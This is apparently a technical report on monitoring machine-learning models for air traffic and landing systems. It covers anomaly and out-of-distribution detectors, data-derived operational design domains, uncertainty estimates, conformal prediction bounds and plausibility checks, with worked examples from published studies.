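Autoencoders can miss unusual inputs because they can rebuild some inputs well even when nothing similar was in the training data. Take a simple autoencoder that compresses the standardised distance and height into their average, then uses that average to rebuild both. It rebuilds (2, 2) perfectly and turns (2, −2) into (0, 0), a large error. But it also rebuilds (10, 10) perfectly, even though that point is an aircraft 26 miles out at 7,900 feet, far outside the training data, with a Mahalanobis distance of 10.5. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) shows failures on both tabular data and images, and concludes that they are not just rare edge cases.

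### Distance in a network's internal features

A monitor can also use the predictor's internal features, the numbers that a neural network computes just before its final output. For a classifier, the usual score is the Mahalanobis distance from the new input's features to those of the nearest class. Developers set the threshold using familiar examples, as with the other scores. Comparing features suits images and long trajectories, where distances between raw inputs are a poor measure of similarity.

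But a network learns the features that help with its own task, which may not distinguish familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used this distance to detect photographs of dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats', and the AUC was 0.54, barely better than guessing.

Even when some features distinguished unfamiliar images from familiar ones, irrelevant features often hid the difference. In four larger classifiers, keeping only the features most useful for detecting a particular set of unfamiliar images raised the AUC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But choosing those features required already having the unfamiliar images. In one network, keeping the features that helped with one set made detection worse on two others.

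A go-around model could have the same problem. If it has learned to rely on an aircraft's speed and the gap to the aircraft ahead, a flight on an unfamiliar arrival route may produce internal features similar to those of familiar flights, even though its position is far from any in the training data.

Helping a model cope with a change can make the change harder to detect. Runway-centred coordinates help a time-to-fly model transfer to another airport, but a monitor that uses only those coordinates may be unable to distinguish the new airport from the old one. Li and colleagues argue that developers should decide whether they want the model to detect a change or cope with it, since for mild changes predicting well is often better than raising an alarm.

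### Detectors tried on approaches

Researchers have tested several of these methods on real approaches, mostly to find unstable ones. At Singapore Changi, Goh, Singh and colleagues, in *Interpretable Tracking and Detection of Unstable Approaches Using Tunnel Gaussian Process*, turned their earlier model of normal landings into a detector. The model gives an expected value *μ*\* and a spread *σ*\* at each point along the final approach, and the score is

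*Z* = (*x* − *μ*\*) / *σ*\*

The team computed separate scores for position, forward speed, sideways speed and descent rate, and counted any score above 2 or below -2 as an anomaly. They trained the model on one month of landings by 2,212 medium and 2,305 heavy aircraft. They then applied it to all 14 go-arounds that a surveillance system recorded on one runway over four months.

Every go-around had at least one anomaly, and most of the anomalies fitted the reason the pilot reported. One pilot reported a tailwind and a high approach, and the aircraft's position was anomalous from 7.6 to 0.5 miles out. But in a go-around attributed to a 21-knot tailwind and losing sight of the runway, only the sideways speed was anomalous, for less than a tenth of a mile.

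The study does not report scores for ordinary landings, so the false alarm rate is unknown and could be high. If the scores follow a bell curve and are independent, 17% of ordinary flights would have at least one of the four scores beyond 2 at any given moment, and more would at some point during the approach. The researchers suggest warning controllers only about anomalies that persist, for example over 0.3 nautical miles. This rule would probably remove many false alarms, and it would still flag 13 of the 14 go-arounds.

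Bonifazi, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling and Detecting Anomalous Safety Events in Approach Flights Using ADS-B Data*, studied a year of arrivals at Amsterdam Schiphol. They first used a range check, which tested whether each aircraft was within one degree of the runway's extended centreline by a set height. It flagged only two approaches in 2018, one of which was a data error. Neither was on the Dutch transport inspectorate's list of 48 unstable approaches that year.

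The team then fitted a separate Gaussian mixture for each of three parts of the last ten miles. The inputs were the distance and time to the runway, the aircraft's kinetic and potential energy per kilogram, and how quickly these energies were changing. The team calculated the energies from the aircraft's height and its airspeed, corrected for wind. The detector flagged an approach if at least two points in the last seven miles had a density below the threshold. Because the time to the runway is known only after landing, the detector in this form is suited to reviewing past flights.

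Only 31 of the 48 reported cases were in the ADS-B data, partly because the receiver was 40 km away and often lost aircraft at low altitude.

| Share of points below the density threshold | Reported unstable approaches found, out of 31 | Share of all approaches flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 (26%) | 1.6% |
| 0.5% | 9 (29%) | 4.8% |
| 2% | 15 (48%) | 12.7% |
| 10% | 29 (94%) | 42.8% |

Bonifazi and colleagues recommend the 0.1% threshold, which flags about 3,000 approaches a year. A 0.5% threshold flags three times as many but finds only one more reported case. But not all the other flagged approaches are false alarms. The team cites an estimate that about 3% of approaches are unstable, which at Schiphol would be more than 6,000 a year, so the official list of 48 must leave out nearly all of them. The study can therefore measure how many reported cases the detector finds, but not how many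 of its warnings are right.

In one case the detector found, the crew had accepted a shortcut and was too high. Some of the flight's measurements were within their normal ranges, but the combination was unusual.

An unusual flight may still be harmless. *Novel Active Learning Framework for Anomaly Detection in Aviation*, by Memarzadeh, Matthews and colleagues, addresses this with SALAD, a method that uses expert labels for a few flights. SALAD trains a neural network on many unlabelled approaches and a few labelled ones, so that flights of the same kind form compact groups in the network's internal features. It then selects the flights that would be most informative for experts to label next, and trains again with the new labels.

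The team tested SALAD on flight recorder data from 30,522 approaches, each with 19 variables over 160 seconds. About 67% were normal, 23% had a speed anomaly, 7% a path anomaly and 3% a late flap extension. The network classified 75% of test flights correctly with 200 labelled flights (0.8% of the training data), and more than 85% with 600. The abstract calls its performance reliable with 1% of the data labelled, but a classifier that always answered "normal" would be right for about 67% of flights.

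A second experiment simulated anomalies that nobody had anticipated. The network started with five normal flights and five with speed anomalies, and received ten new labels in each round. It recognised at least 60% of each kind of anomaly after 130 to 180 labels with the better selection methods, compared with 460 with random selection. SALAD can find new kinds of anomaly quickly, as long as an expert is available to recognise them.

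The studies at Changi and Schiphol and the SALAD experiments all measure how well a detector finds unusual or unstable flights, but not whether a time-to-fly or trajectory model predicts badly on them. A model may predict the exact landing time of an aircraft slightly too high and fast, yet miss that of a stable aircraft that lands two minutes later than predicted because a controller lengthened its route. To find out whether the model does worse on unusual flights, a developer would have to run it on the same flights and compare its errors on those the detector flags with its errors on the rest.

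### Deriving an operational design domain from data

Engineers may not know in advance which combinations of conditions belong in an ODD. In January 2026, researchers at DLR, the German Aerospace Center, published a way to derive one from recorded data. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, place a smooth bump, or kernel, on each recorded condition *x*ᵢ:

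*α*ᵢ(*x*) = exp[−½ (*x* − *x*ᵢ)ᵀ *Σ*ᵢ⁻¹ (*x* − *x*ᵢ)]

The value is 1 at the recorded condition and falls towards 0 further away. The method then combines all the bumps into one affinity score:

*α*(*x*) = 1 − (1 − *α*₁(*x*)) × … × (1 − *α*ₙ(*x*))

If a new condition has an affinity of 0.5 to one recorded condition and 0.4 to another, its combined affinity is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. The matrix *Σ*ᵢ sets the width of each bump. Bumps are wide where recorded conditions are close together and narrow around isolated ones, so a single odd record adds little to the ODD.

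The developer chooses what share of familiar conditions the ODD may wrongly exclude, such as 10%, and sets the threshold so that it excludes that share of the records not used to build the ODD. If the developer also has examples of conditions that must stay outside the ODD, the method shrinks the bumps nearest to those examples until the examples' affinity is low enough.

The team tested the method on data for a system that prevents mid-air collisions, whose true ODD they already knew. They used 622,110 recorded conditions for its vertical part and 385,925 for its horizontal part. More than 99% of the test conditions that the derived ODD accepted were inside the true one. But with the allowance set at 10%, the derived ODD accepted only 59% of the valid conditions for the vertical part and 46% for the horizontal part. The 10% allowance applies to new conditions like those in the records, and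 the records did not cover large parts of the true ODD.

The kernel method's main advantage is that it can leave holes in the region it accepts. A simpler approach draws the smallest convex shape, one without dents or holes, around all the data. When the researchers removed one region from the vertical data, the convex shape still accepted 55% of test points there. The kernel method accepted 4.2%, which fell to 0.55% when the researchers gave it points from the region as examples to exclude.

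Such examples help only with inputs that resemble them. Li and colleagues gave an image classifier an extra class for unfamiliar objects, with cups and skyscrapers as examples. The classifier then classed bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters or mice. Similarly, examples of thunderstorm arrivals would probably not help a monitor reject approaches on a redesigned route.

Christensen and colleagues stress that the method shows where data are dense, not where operation is safe. An unsafe condition that appears in the records becomes part of the ODD. They also did not test what happens when conditions change between development and use. When data are sparse, the result can depend heavily on the width of the bumps. In a test with five features, fewer than approach models often have, the overlap between the derived and true ODDs at a fixed threshold of 0.5 was at most 3% with the default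 width and up to 59% with a narrower one.

### Unfamiliarity and error on runway images

One objection to all these detectors is that unfamiliarity is a poor predictor of error. Guérin and colleagues argue that a monitor's purpose is to reject wrong predictions, so developers should judge it by how many of them it rejects. They compared six monitors for image classifiers and found that the best monitor for detecting unfamiliar images was not always the best for detecting errors. They also made a small, easy improvement to one monitor by fitting it without the training examples that the classifier got wrong, which raised the share of errors the monitor caught from 75% to 77%.

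The objection is stronger for timing models than for the classifiers that Guérin and colleagues used. A time-to-fly model can be right about any flight that lands, because each one has a true time, whereas a classifier cannot correctly label a kind of object it never learned.

Dario and colleagues published the most useful test so far in April 2026. It covers a camera task, finding the runway in an image, and no comparable measurements seem to exist for trajectory or timing models. They trained their network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. The network was wrong on 20.2% of the test images, meaning that it missed the runway, marked it too inaccurately or marked something else as a runway.

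The team added three monitors. One of them, the ODD monitor, checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within set limits, such as at most 3 nautical miles from the runway and a path angle between 2.2 and 3.8 degrees. It does not check the weather because the dataset has no weather information.

The out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor measures each image's brightness, saturation, number of edges and entropy (how varied the image is). It rejects the image if any of these is at the extreme end of its range in the training images.

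The out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor uses the network's internal features. The team grouped the features from correct detections in the training images and drew the smallest box that contained each group. The monitor rejects a detection whose features lie outside every box.

| Monitors | Wrong and rejected | Wrong but accepted | Right but rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
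| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| OMS | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| ODD and OOD | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% |
| ODD and OMS | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% |
| OOD and OMS | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

All percentages are shares of the 2,212 images. Together the monitors caught about half of the network's errors, but they also rejected 31% of all images even though the network was right about them. Dario and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the system unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

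They describe the monitors as complementary because the errors caught by each one nearly add up to the total caught by the monitors combined. Monitors that rejected images at random would show the same pattern. The OOD monitor rejected 19.1% of the images and caught errors on 4.1% of all images, while rejecting as many at random would catch errors on 3.9%. The ODD monitor caught errors on 4.6%, compared with 4.1% at random. Only the OMS monitor did much better than chance, with 4.0% compared with 2.1%.

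The monitors therefore reduced the network's error rate only slightly, from 20.2% on the full set of images to 17.7% on those that passed all three. On ordinary images, these results support Guérin and colleagues. But the ODD monitor is also meant to keep the system within the conditions its designers specified, even where the network is right outside them.

The argument for complementary monitors is stronger when the images themselves change. The team altered the test images in five ways, such as adding fog or noise, at three levels of severity. The ODD monitor cannot detect these changes because the aircraft's position and attitude stay the same.

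| Images | Network wrong | Rejected by OOD monitor | Wrong but accepted by OOD monitor | Wrong but accepted by OMS monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20.2% | 19.1% | 16.1% | 16.2% |
| Medium fog | 26.1% | 78.6% | 6.2% | 20.4% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 19.4% | 32.7% | 32.6% |
| Strong noise | 81.6% | 100% | 0% | 76.9% |

Strong noise made the network wrong on most images. The OOD monitor rejected all of them, but the OMS monitor, which used internal features, missed nearly all the errors.

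The network was wrong only slightly more often on foggy images than on clear ones, yet the OOD monitor rejected 79% of the foggy images, most of which the network had handled correctly. Dario and colleagues consider this rejection rate acceptable because such conditions are rare, but it might not be acceptable at an airport with frequent fog.

Frosted blur nearly doubled the network's errors, and neither monitor detected many of them. The OOD monitor rejected about as many blurred images as unaltered ones, probably because the blur barely changed the four properties that monitor measures.

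### Monitoring recent errors

When the true outcome is known soon after a prediction, a monitor can measure the error directly. Research on self-driving cars uses this approach for models that predict the movements of other road users. Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, point out that when these models fail, their predictions often remain plausible and their reported uncertainty does not rise. Their monitor therefore tracks the prediction errors to detect changes in their pattern.

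A standard way to do this is to keep a running total of unusually large errors:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *e*ₜ − *k*)

Here *e*ₜ is the latest error and *k* is an allowance set somewhat above the usual error. Suppose a landing-time model has an average error of 5 seconds and the developer sets *k* to 8. On ordinary days the total stays near zero. If a new arrival route raises the errors to 20 seconds, the total grows by 12 per landing and reaches an alarm level of 60 on the fifth landing.

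*Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) found that prediction errors on the road switch between low and high levels as traffic changes. Its detection method therefore adjusts the alarm threshold to the current error level. An approach model would need a similar adjustment, because its errors are larger while controllers are still turning aircraft towards the runway than on the final approach.

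Such a monitor can detect a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged, but only after several flights have landed, so it cannot protect the first aircraft affected.

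## Estimating uncertainty and checking outputs

A developer can also look for warning signs in the model's output, either by having the model output an uncertainty estimate with each prediction or by checking whether the prediction is physically plausible.

### Variable flights and missing data

Two aircraft at the same point, with the same speed and wind, can land 20 seconds apart because one crew slows down earlier. Training on more flights would not help the model predict this difference, because its inputs don't show the crew's plan. Statisticians call this kind of uncertainty aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too few training examples, and it shrinks as the developer collects more.

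Many models represent only the variability of flights. *AeroCast* (2026), for example, predicts the paths of airborne obstacles that do not report their position. The spread of its predictions reflects measurement noise and variable behaviour, but not uncertainty caused by a lack of data.

When a model trained on approaches with headwinds of up to 25 knots predicts an approach in a 45-knot headwind, the uncertainty is mostly epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of relevant training data. A model of this kind leaves that uncertainty out of its estimate.

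### What a Gaussian, quantiles and an ensemble express

The simplest method has the network output two numbers, a predicted time *μ* and a standard deviation *σ*, which together define a bell curve, or Gaussian. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood, which for one flight is

½ log(2π*σ*²) + (*y* − *μ*)² / 2*σ*²

The first term penalises a wide spread, and the second penalises an error that is large compared with the spread. For a group of similar flights, the total is lowest when *σ*² equals the model's average squared error. If the model predicts 160 seconds for three flights that took 150, 160 and 170 seconds, the best *σ* is 8.2 seconds.

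Nothing in this total makes *σ* grow where there were no training flights, so it may either grow or shrink there. Developers commonly keep *σ* positive by taking the exponential of the network's raw output (Förster and Fricke, *Probabilistic Prediction of Estimated Time of Arrival*, 2024). If that output rises by 0.02 per knot of wind at the edge of the training data and continues at the same slope, *σ* is 49% larger twenty knots further on. If the output falls by 0.02 per knot instead, *σ* is 33% smaller, and the model predicts less uncertainty as the wind gets stronger.

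Quantile regression predicts quantiles, such as the time by which 95% of similar flights land, without assuming a bell curve. For this quantile, the training penalty is 0.95 for each second a flight lands after the predicted time and 0.05 for each second it lands before. The total penalty is lowest when 5% of flights land later than predicted. Two quantiles form an interval that can extend further on the late side, which suits landings because delays can be long. But the quantiles also describe only how past flights varied. A quantile regression forest calculates them from the training flights stored in each tree's final groups, so its interval for a 45-knot wind is the same as for the strongest wind in the training data.

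An ensemble trains several networks from different random starting points. If each one outputs a Gaussian, the combined variance has two parts, which *Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and trajectory optimisation* (2025) separates for forecasts of pedestrians' movements:

total variance = average of the networks' variances + variance of their means

The average of the networks' variances estimates how much flights vary, and the variance of their means reflects lack of data. Suppose three networks each give a standard deviation of 6 seconds. In a familiar wind they predict 149, 150 and 151 seconds, and the combined standard deviation is 6.1 seconds. At 45 knots they predict 170, 184 and 198 seconds, and the combined standard deviation rises to 12.9 seconds. If they all extended the same trend and predicted 183, 184 and 185 seconds at 45 knots, the combined standard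 deviation would stay at 6.1 seconds.

| Method | Variability of flights | Lack of data | On an unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted Gaussian | Learned spread | Not represented | Continues the trend in spread, so it may widen or narrow |
| Quantile regression | Learned quantiles | Not represented | Continues the trend, or stays constant in a forest |
| Ensemble of Gaussians | Average variance | Disagreement between networks | Widens if the networks disagree |
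| Gaussian process | Noise variance | Distance from the training data | Widens up to the prior spread, with a suitable kernel |

Hodgkin and colleagues compared the last two methods, an ensemble of eight networks and a Gaussian process, on climbs by ten aircraft types. Both were about 20% better on average than a single fixed distribution for each type. The ensemble tended to do better for types with more than about 20,000 climbs in the data, and the Gaussian process more often did better for rarer types. The test flights came from the same 60 days as the training flights, so the comparison doesn't show which method gives better warning of unfamiliar climbs.

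### Phoenix arrivals in August and December

Förster and Fricke measured how a change of season affects a model's uncertainty estimates. They predicted the remaining flight time of arrivals at Phoenix Sky Harbor airport in Arizona, from entry into the surrounding terminal airspace to the runway threshold. The inputs included each aircraft's position and velocity, its weight class, the time, and the latest airport weather report. They trained their models on 1–16 August 2022 and tested them on 22–28 August.

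They tried four kinds of model: a quantile regression forest, a mixture density network, Monte Carlo dropout and a Bayesian neural network. The mixture density network outputs several bell curves and a weight for each. The last two imitate an ensemble with a single network. Monte Carlo dropout runs the network many times, switching off random units each time, and a Bayesian neural network draws its weights from learned probability distributions.

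The team scored the models by comparing each predicted distribution with the actual time. For a forecast of a single value, the score equals the absolute error. On the August test week, the mixture network scored 16.3 seconds, the forest 16.6, dropout 17.4 and the Bayesian network 21.9.

The team examined the mixture network's calibration, meaning the agreement between its stated probabilities and the observed frequencies. In the August test, its intervals contained slightly too few flights. On flights from 1–7 December, the same model's intervals contained far too few, a result the researchers call a "massive underestimation of uncertainty". They give no accuracy figure for December, so it is unclear how much the predictions themselves got worse.

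Only the mixture network was tested on the December flights, because it had the best August score. Its bell curves represent the variability of flights, so there was little reason to expect them to widen. The dropout and Bayesian networks are meant to represent a lack of data to some extent, but nobody tested whether their intervals were more reliable on the December flights. Developers normally select a model by its score on familiar traffic, so they can easily discard the one that would have given a warning on unfamiliar traffic.

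The team also checked which inputs correlated with the predicted variance in the August test week. The rank correlation was 0.86 for altitude and 0.78 for the aircraft's speed. Altitude and speed are both higher far from the runway. For wind speed, which was also an input, the correlation was 0.004, which gives no sign that the model would predict a larger variance in a strong wind. This is only weak evidence that the model did not use wind, because the calculation pooled flights at all distances, and the effect of distance could hide a modest effect of wind.

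### Landing times at Incheon

The Incheon model of Kim and colleagues, published in December 2025, also outputs a Gaussian for each aircraft. Its average error was 38.1 seconds, 32% lower than the 55.8 seconds of the best competing model, a boosted-tree method. Its root mean square error, which gives large misses more weight, was 58.5 seconds, compared with 82.0 for the boosted-tree method.

The gain in predicting the landing order was much smaller. The Incheon model's rank correlation of 0.982 means it put about 99.1% of aircraft pairs in the right order, compared with 98.9% for the boosted trees. Most pairs are easy because the two aircraft are far apart, so this figure is weak evidence of how well the model orders the close pairs, where controllers have to decide which aircraft lands first.

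The evidence on uncertainty consists of two traffic scenes. In one, a turn away from the usual path under heavy cloud widened the predicted spread for the aircraft behind. In the other, the weather was good, most aircraft followed their usual paths, and the predicted spread was very small even for distant aircraft. Two aircraft, one from each scene, had nearly the same position but very different predicted times and spreads, so the model responds to the surrounding traffic. Kim and colleagues do not report how often landings fell inside the predicted intervals, so the model's calibration is unknown.

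They name two main limits on the predictions. The model has no weather input, and it predicts a Gaussian, which is symmetric with one peak, while real landing times may be skewed or have several peaks. Suppose an aircraft is equally likely to land in 600 seconds, if the controller gives it a shortcut, or in 900, if not. The best-fitting Gaussian has a mean of 750 seconds and a standard deviation of 150. Its central 50% interval runs from 649 to 851 seconds, when the aircraft will almost certainly not land. A mixture of Gaussians can represent both times, but the Phoenix network used a mixture and its intervals still failed in December.

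The model also treats the uncertainties of different aircraft as independent after accounting for the whole scene, which affects the estimated probability of each landing order. Suppose it predicts that one aircraft will land in 600 seconds and another in 620, each with a standard deviation of 20 seconds. If the errors are independent, the second aircraft has a 24% chance of landing first. That chance falls to 6% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8, for example because a slow leader would delay both aircraft. Kim and colleagues assumed independence because modelling the correlations would take much more computation.

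### A bound from past errors

A calibrated model can still be useless if it gives every flight the same very wide interval. A more accurate model can also be slightly less well calibrated, as Petit and colleagues found with their larger models. Conformal prediction can be applied to any model's predictions, and it uses the model's past errors to build intervals with a guaranteed hit rate, without assuming that those errors follow a bell curve.

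The split version, which *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) sets out for classifying trajectories, requires calibration flights that the developer kept out of training. For a timing model, the developer runs the model on all *n* of them, records each absolute error |*y* − *f*(*x*)|, and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. For a miss rate *α*, the bound is the error at position

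*k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up

With 999 past errors and a 5% miss rate, *k* = 1,000 × 0.95 = 950, so the bound is the 950th smallest error. The interval for a new flight is the predicted time plus or minus this bound.

The guarantee comes from ranking the new flight's error together with the 999 past ones, 1,000 errors in all. If the new flight arises in the same way as the old ones, every ordering of these errors is equally likely, a condition that statisticians call exchangeability. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. It is within the bound exactly when it ranks among the lowest 950, so the chance that the bound holds is 95%.

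The method needs at least 19 past errors for a 5% miss rate and 99 for a 1% miss rate. JFK's runway 13R receives about 99 landings a year, and because they cluster on a few days, they are not exchangeable with a landing on another day.

The guarantee also holds only on average across flights, not for each kind of flight. *Multi-Agent Reachability Calibration with Conformal Prediction* (2023), which includes an example of an aircraft landing on a runway that vehicles may enter, notes that conformal prediction can't guarantee a coverage rate for a particular input. Its method therefore starts from predicted quantiles, which can differ between inputs, and uses the past errors only to stretch them.

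### How a change in the flights breaks the guarantee

Suppose the 999 errors are spread evenly from 0 to 20 seconds, so the bound is 19 seconds. A change at the airport then adds 5 seconds to every error. Errors now range from 5 to 25 seconds, and only the 70% of flights whose errors would have been 14 seconds or less before the change stay within the bound. The miss rate is 30% instead of the intended 5%, but the interval is unchanged. If a redesigned route adds two minutes to every flight and the model doesn't account for it, every landing falls outside the interval.

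An error bound can cover fewer flights than intended even when the errors for each kind of flight stay the same. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes how this happens when harder cases become more common. For example, if 5% of the calibration flights have strong headwinds and errors spread evenly up to 40 seconds, and the rest have errors spread evenly up to 20 seconds, the 95% bound is 19.5 seconds. It covers 97% of the ordinary flights but only 49% of those in strong headwinds. In a winter when 30% of flights have strong headwinds, it covers 83% overall.

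Because this is a covariate shift, a developer can correct for it by reweighting the past errors. Each calibration flight gets the weight

*w*(*x*) = *p*ₙₑ𝓌(*x*) / *p*ₒₗ𝒹(*x*)

which is how common its conditions are now divided by how common they were in the calibration data. Strong-wind flights get a weight of 30/5 = 6, and the others get 70/95 = 0.74. The new bound is the error below which 95% of the total weight lies.

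| Case | Strong-wind flights | Bound | Flights within the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration period | 5% | 19.5 s | 95% |
| Winter, same bound | 30% | 19.5 s | 83% |
| Winter, reweighted errors | 30% | 33.3 s | 95% |

*Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) states that reweighting works only if the weights are correct. The weights can't be computed if the calibration data contain no comparable flights. If every past headwind was 25 knots or less, the denominator of the weight for a 45-knot headwind is zero. Reweighting only changes how much each known error counts, and none of those errors shows how the model behaves at 45 knots.

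As a safeguard, the full formula also gives the new flight a weight and treats its error as unlimited. If the 999 past flights have a total weight of 999 and the new one has a weight of 53 or more, the new flight holds over 5% of the total and the method returns an infinite interval. That is the right result, since the operator can see from it not to rely on the model. But in practice developers estimate the weights from data, and in a region without flights that estimate is itself an extrapolation, so the new flight could get a small weight and a narrow interval.

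Reweighting by wind also can't correct a concept shift. After a route redesign, the model's error on an old flight doesn't represent its error on the new route, even at the same position and in the same wind, so changing the old flight's weight doesn't help.

Other versions of the method replace the weights with different assumptions. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) assumes a known limit on how far the new distribution can be from the old. If the change can move at most 3% of the probability, a bound that covers 98% of old flights still covers at least 95% of new ones. If it can move 5% or more, no finite bound can guarantee 95% coverage. Such a limit would be hard to set for the first thunderstorm of the season.

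An adaptive version adjusts its target miss rate after each outcome. With a suitable setting, each miss lowers the rate by 0.95 percentage points and each hit raises it by 0.05, so one miss offsets 19 hits. *Probabilistic Forecasting of Inbound Demand Using Conformal Prediction* combines this method with quantile regression to forecast traffic entering Dutch airspace. On about two years of operational data, its intervals were much narrower than those from a simple error margin, and their hit rate was closer to the target. A landing-time model could use the same correction, but its intervals would start adjusting to a new route only after the first few misses.

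Published conformal hit rates for individual approaches seem to come only from camera systems. In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) enlarged the boxes that two networks drew around the runway in an image, aiming for each box to contain the whole runway at least 70% of the time. The enlarged boxes did so in 74% to 77% of cases. The rate exceeded the target partly because the team cautiously divided the permitted 30% of misses equally among the four sides of the box. Before the boxes were enlarged, the networks scored above 96% on a standard measure of overlap, yet their boxes almost never contained the whole runway. Zouzou and colleagues note that the guarantee depends on the calibration images matching the conditions in use, but they did not test what happens when those conditions change.

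### A conformal monitor for flight testing

Test pilots fly manoeuvres to find out how an aircraft behaves, so they need to know when to break one off. Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, built a monitor that is meant to warn the pilot 0.25 seconds before the aircraft exceeds a safety limit. They tested it in simulation with a flight model from the US Air Force's test pilot school. In the simulated manoeuvre, the pilot commands the rudder one way for a second, then the other way for a second. A flight counted as unsafe if the sideways acceleration reached 0.5 g.

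The team repeatedly drew the aircraft's unknown properties at random and simulated the manoeuvre until they had 50 unsafe flights, along with many safe ones. From each unsafe flight they took the measurements made 0.25 seconds before the limit. During a new flight, the monitor works in three steps:

1. A linear model uses the last three sets of measurements to predict the aircraft's state 0.25 seconds ahead.
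2. The monitor calculates the squared distance from this predicted state to the nearest unsafe example, and subtracts the squared distance to the nearest safe one. A low score means that the state resembles the unsafe examples more closely.
3. It issues an alert if the score is at or below a threshold.

To set the threshold using conformal prediction, the team calculated the same score for each of the 50 unsafe examples, leaving that example out of the comparison, and sorted the results. For a 10% miss rate, the threshold is the 46th smallest score, because 51 × 0.9 = 45.9, rounded up to 46. With 50 examples, the method can't guarantee a miss rate below about 2%.

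Feldman and colleagues repeated the procedure with ten sets of 50 unsafe flights and tested each monitor on 500 new trajectories. The share of unsafe flights without a timely alert stayed below the guaranteed rate across the range they tried. The guarantee doesn't cover false alarms, so they separately measured how often a safe flight passed without an alert. On this measure, the monitor did better than versions without the prediction step and a check on the current sideways acceleration. It did no better than a simpler monitor that predicted the sideways acceleration and compared it with the limit. The researchers defend their method by arguing that many safety limits are too complex to check this way during flight.

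The monitor also shows the pilot a number between 0 and 1 that rises with risk. In the paper's detailed example of an unsafe flight, the number peaked about 0.25 seconds before the aircraft exceeded the limit. In the safe example, it stayed at its lowest value. A value of 0.6 means that the aircraft's predicted state looks more dangerous than about 60% of the unsafe examples did shortly before they failed. A pilot could easily misread it as a 60% chance of exceeding the limit.

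A quarter of a second is also very short, about the time a person needs just to react to an expected signal. The guarantee holds only if the real aircraft's properties fall within the range used in the simulations, and one purpose of flight testing is to find out when they don't.

A developer could calibrate a go-around model in the same way, by setting its threshold so that it misses at most 10% of past go-arounds. The 10% limit would apply only to future go-arounds that arise the way the past ones did.

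### Checking a camera's output against the runway

Another kind of check ignores the model's confidence and tests whether its outputs are consistent with one another. The clearest example again comes from a camera system, because trajectory and timing models have no published equivalent with comparable tests. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method that satellite navigation receivers use to detect a faulty satellite signal.

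Their network finds the four corners of the runway in an image. It outputs a Gaussian for each corner's horizontal and vertical coordinate, which makes eight predicted values. The runway's dimensions are known, so software can calculate where the corners should appear from any aircraft position and attitude. The software then searches for the position and attitude (six numbers) that best fit the eight predictions.

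With eight values and only six unknowns, the fit is usually imperfect. The check divides each leftover error *r* by the predicted standard deviation *σ* and adds up the squares:

*q* = (*r*₁/*σ*₁)² + … + (*r*₈/*σ*₈)²

If the corner errors follow the predicted Gaussians, *q* follows a chi-squared distribution with 8 − 6 = 2 degrees of freedom, so the chance that it exceeds a threshold *t* is *e*^(−*t*/2). A threshold of 9.2 rejects 1% of good images. Software can calculate *q* during the approach because the calculation doesn't require the aircraft's true position.

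The team trained several networks on images of runway approaches. The one they used to test the check had an average error of 0.8 pixels. On ordinary validation images, *q* closely followed the expected distribution. They then simulated a fault they had seen, in which the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. When they applied this fault to every validation image, the values of *q* were clearly separated from the ordinary ones, because no aircraft position could fit both the correct corners and the misplaced ones.

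The test covers one large, artificial fault, so it does not show how small a fault the check can detect. The check also relies on the predicted standard deviations being accurate. Valentin and colleagues found that theirs should be about 20% larger for full calibration. With that much overconfidence, a threshold meant to reject 1% of good images would reject about 4%. If the network overstated its uncertainty instead, the check would miss more faults.

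The fault check also misses errors that agree with one another. If the network shifts all four corners in the same way, some wrong aircraft position may fit them perfectly, leaving no mismatch to detect. Navigation engineers allow for missed faults by calculating a protection level, which bounds the position error even when the check misses a fault. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (2026) points out that camera landing systems had adopted the fault check without this bound, and develops one for them.

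### Equivalent checks for a trajectory

A trajectory model predicts many positions, and an aircraft must be able to fly from each one to the next. The laws of motion can therefore do the work that the runway's shape does for the camera. For a turn, the limit follows from the bank angle *φ* and the airspeed *v*:

turn rate = *g* tan *φ* / *v*

At 180 knots and a bank of 25 degrees, an aircraft turns at 2.8 degrees per second, so a 90-degree turn takes 32 seconds. A predicted path that makes the turn in ten seconds is impossible for an airliner on a normal approach.

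Deceleration has a similar limit. An aircraft with idle engines and a lift-to-drag ratio of 10 slows by about 1.9 knots per second in level flight. On a 3-degree descent, gravity offsets about half of this, so the aircraft slows by only about 0.9 knots per second. A prediction that the aircraft will slow from 180 to 140 knots in 20 seconds on the glide path would fail the check, but the same slowdown over a minute would pass.

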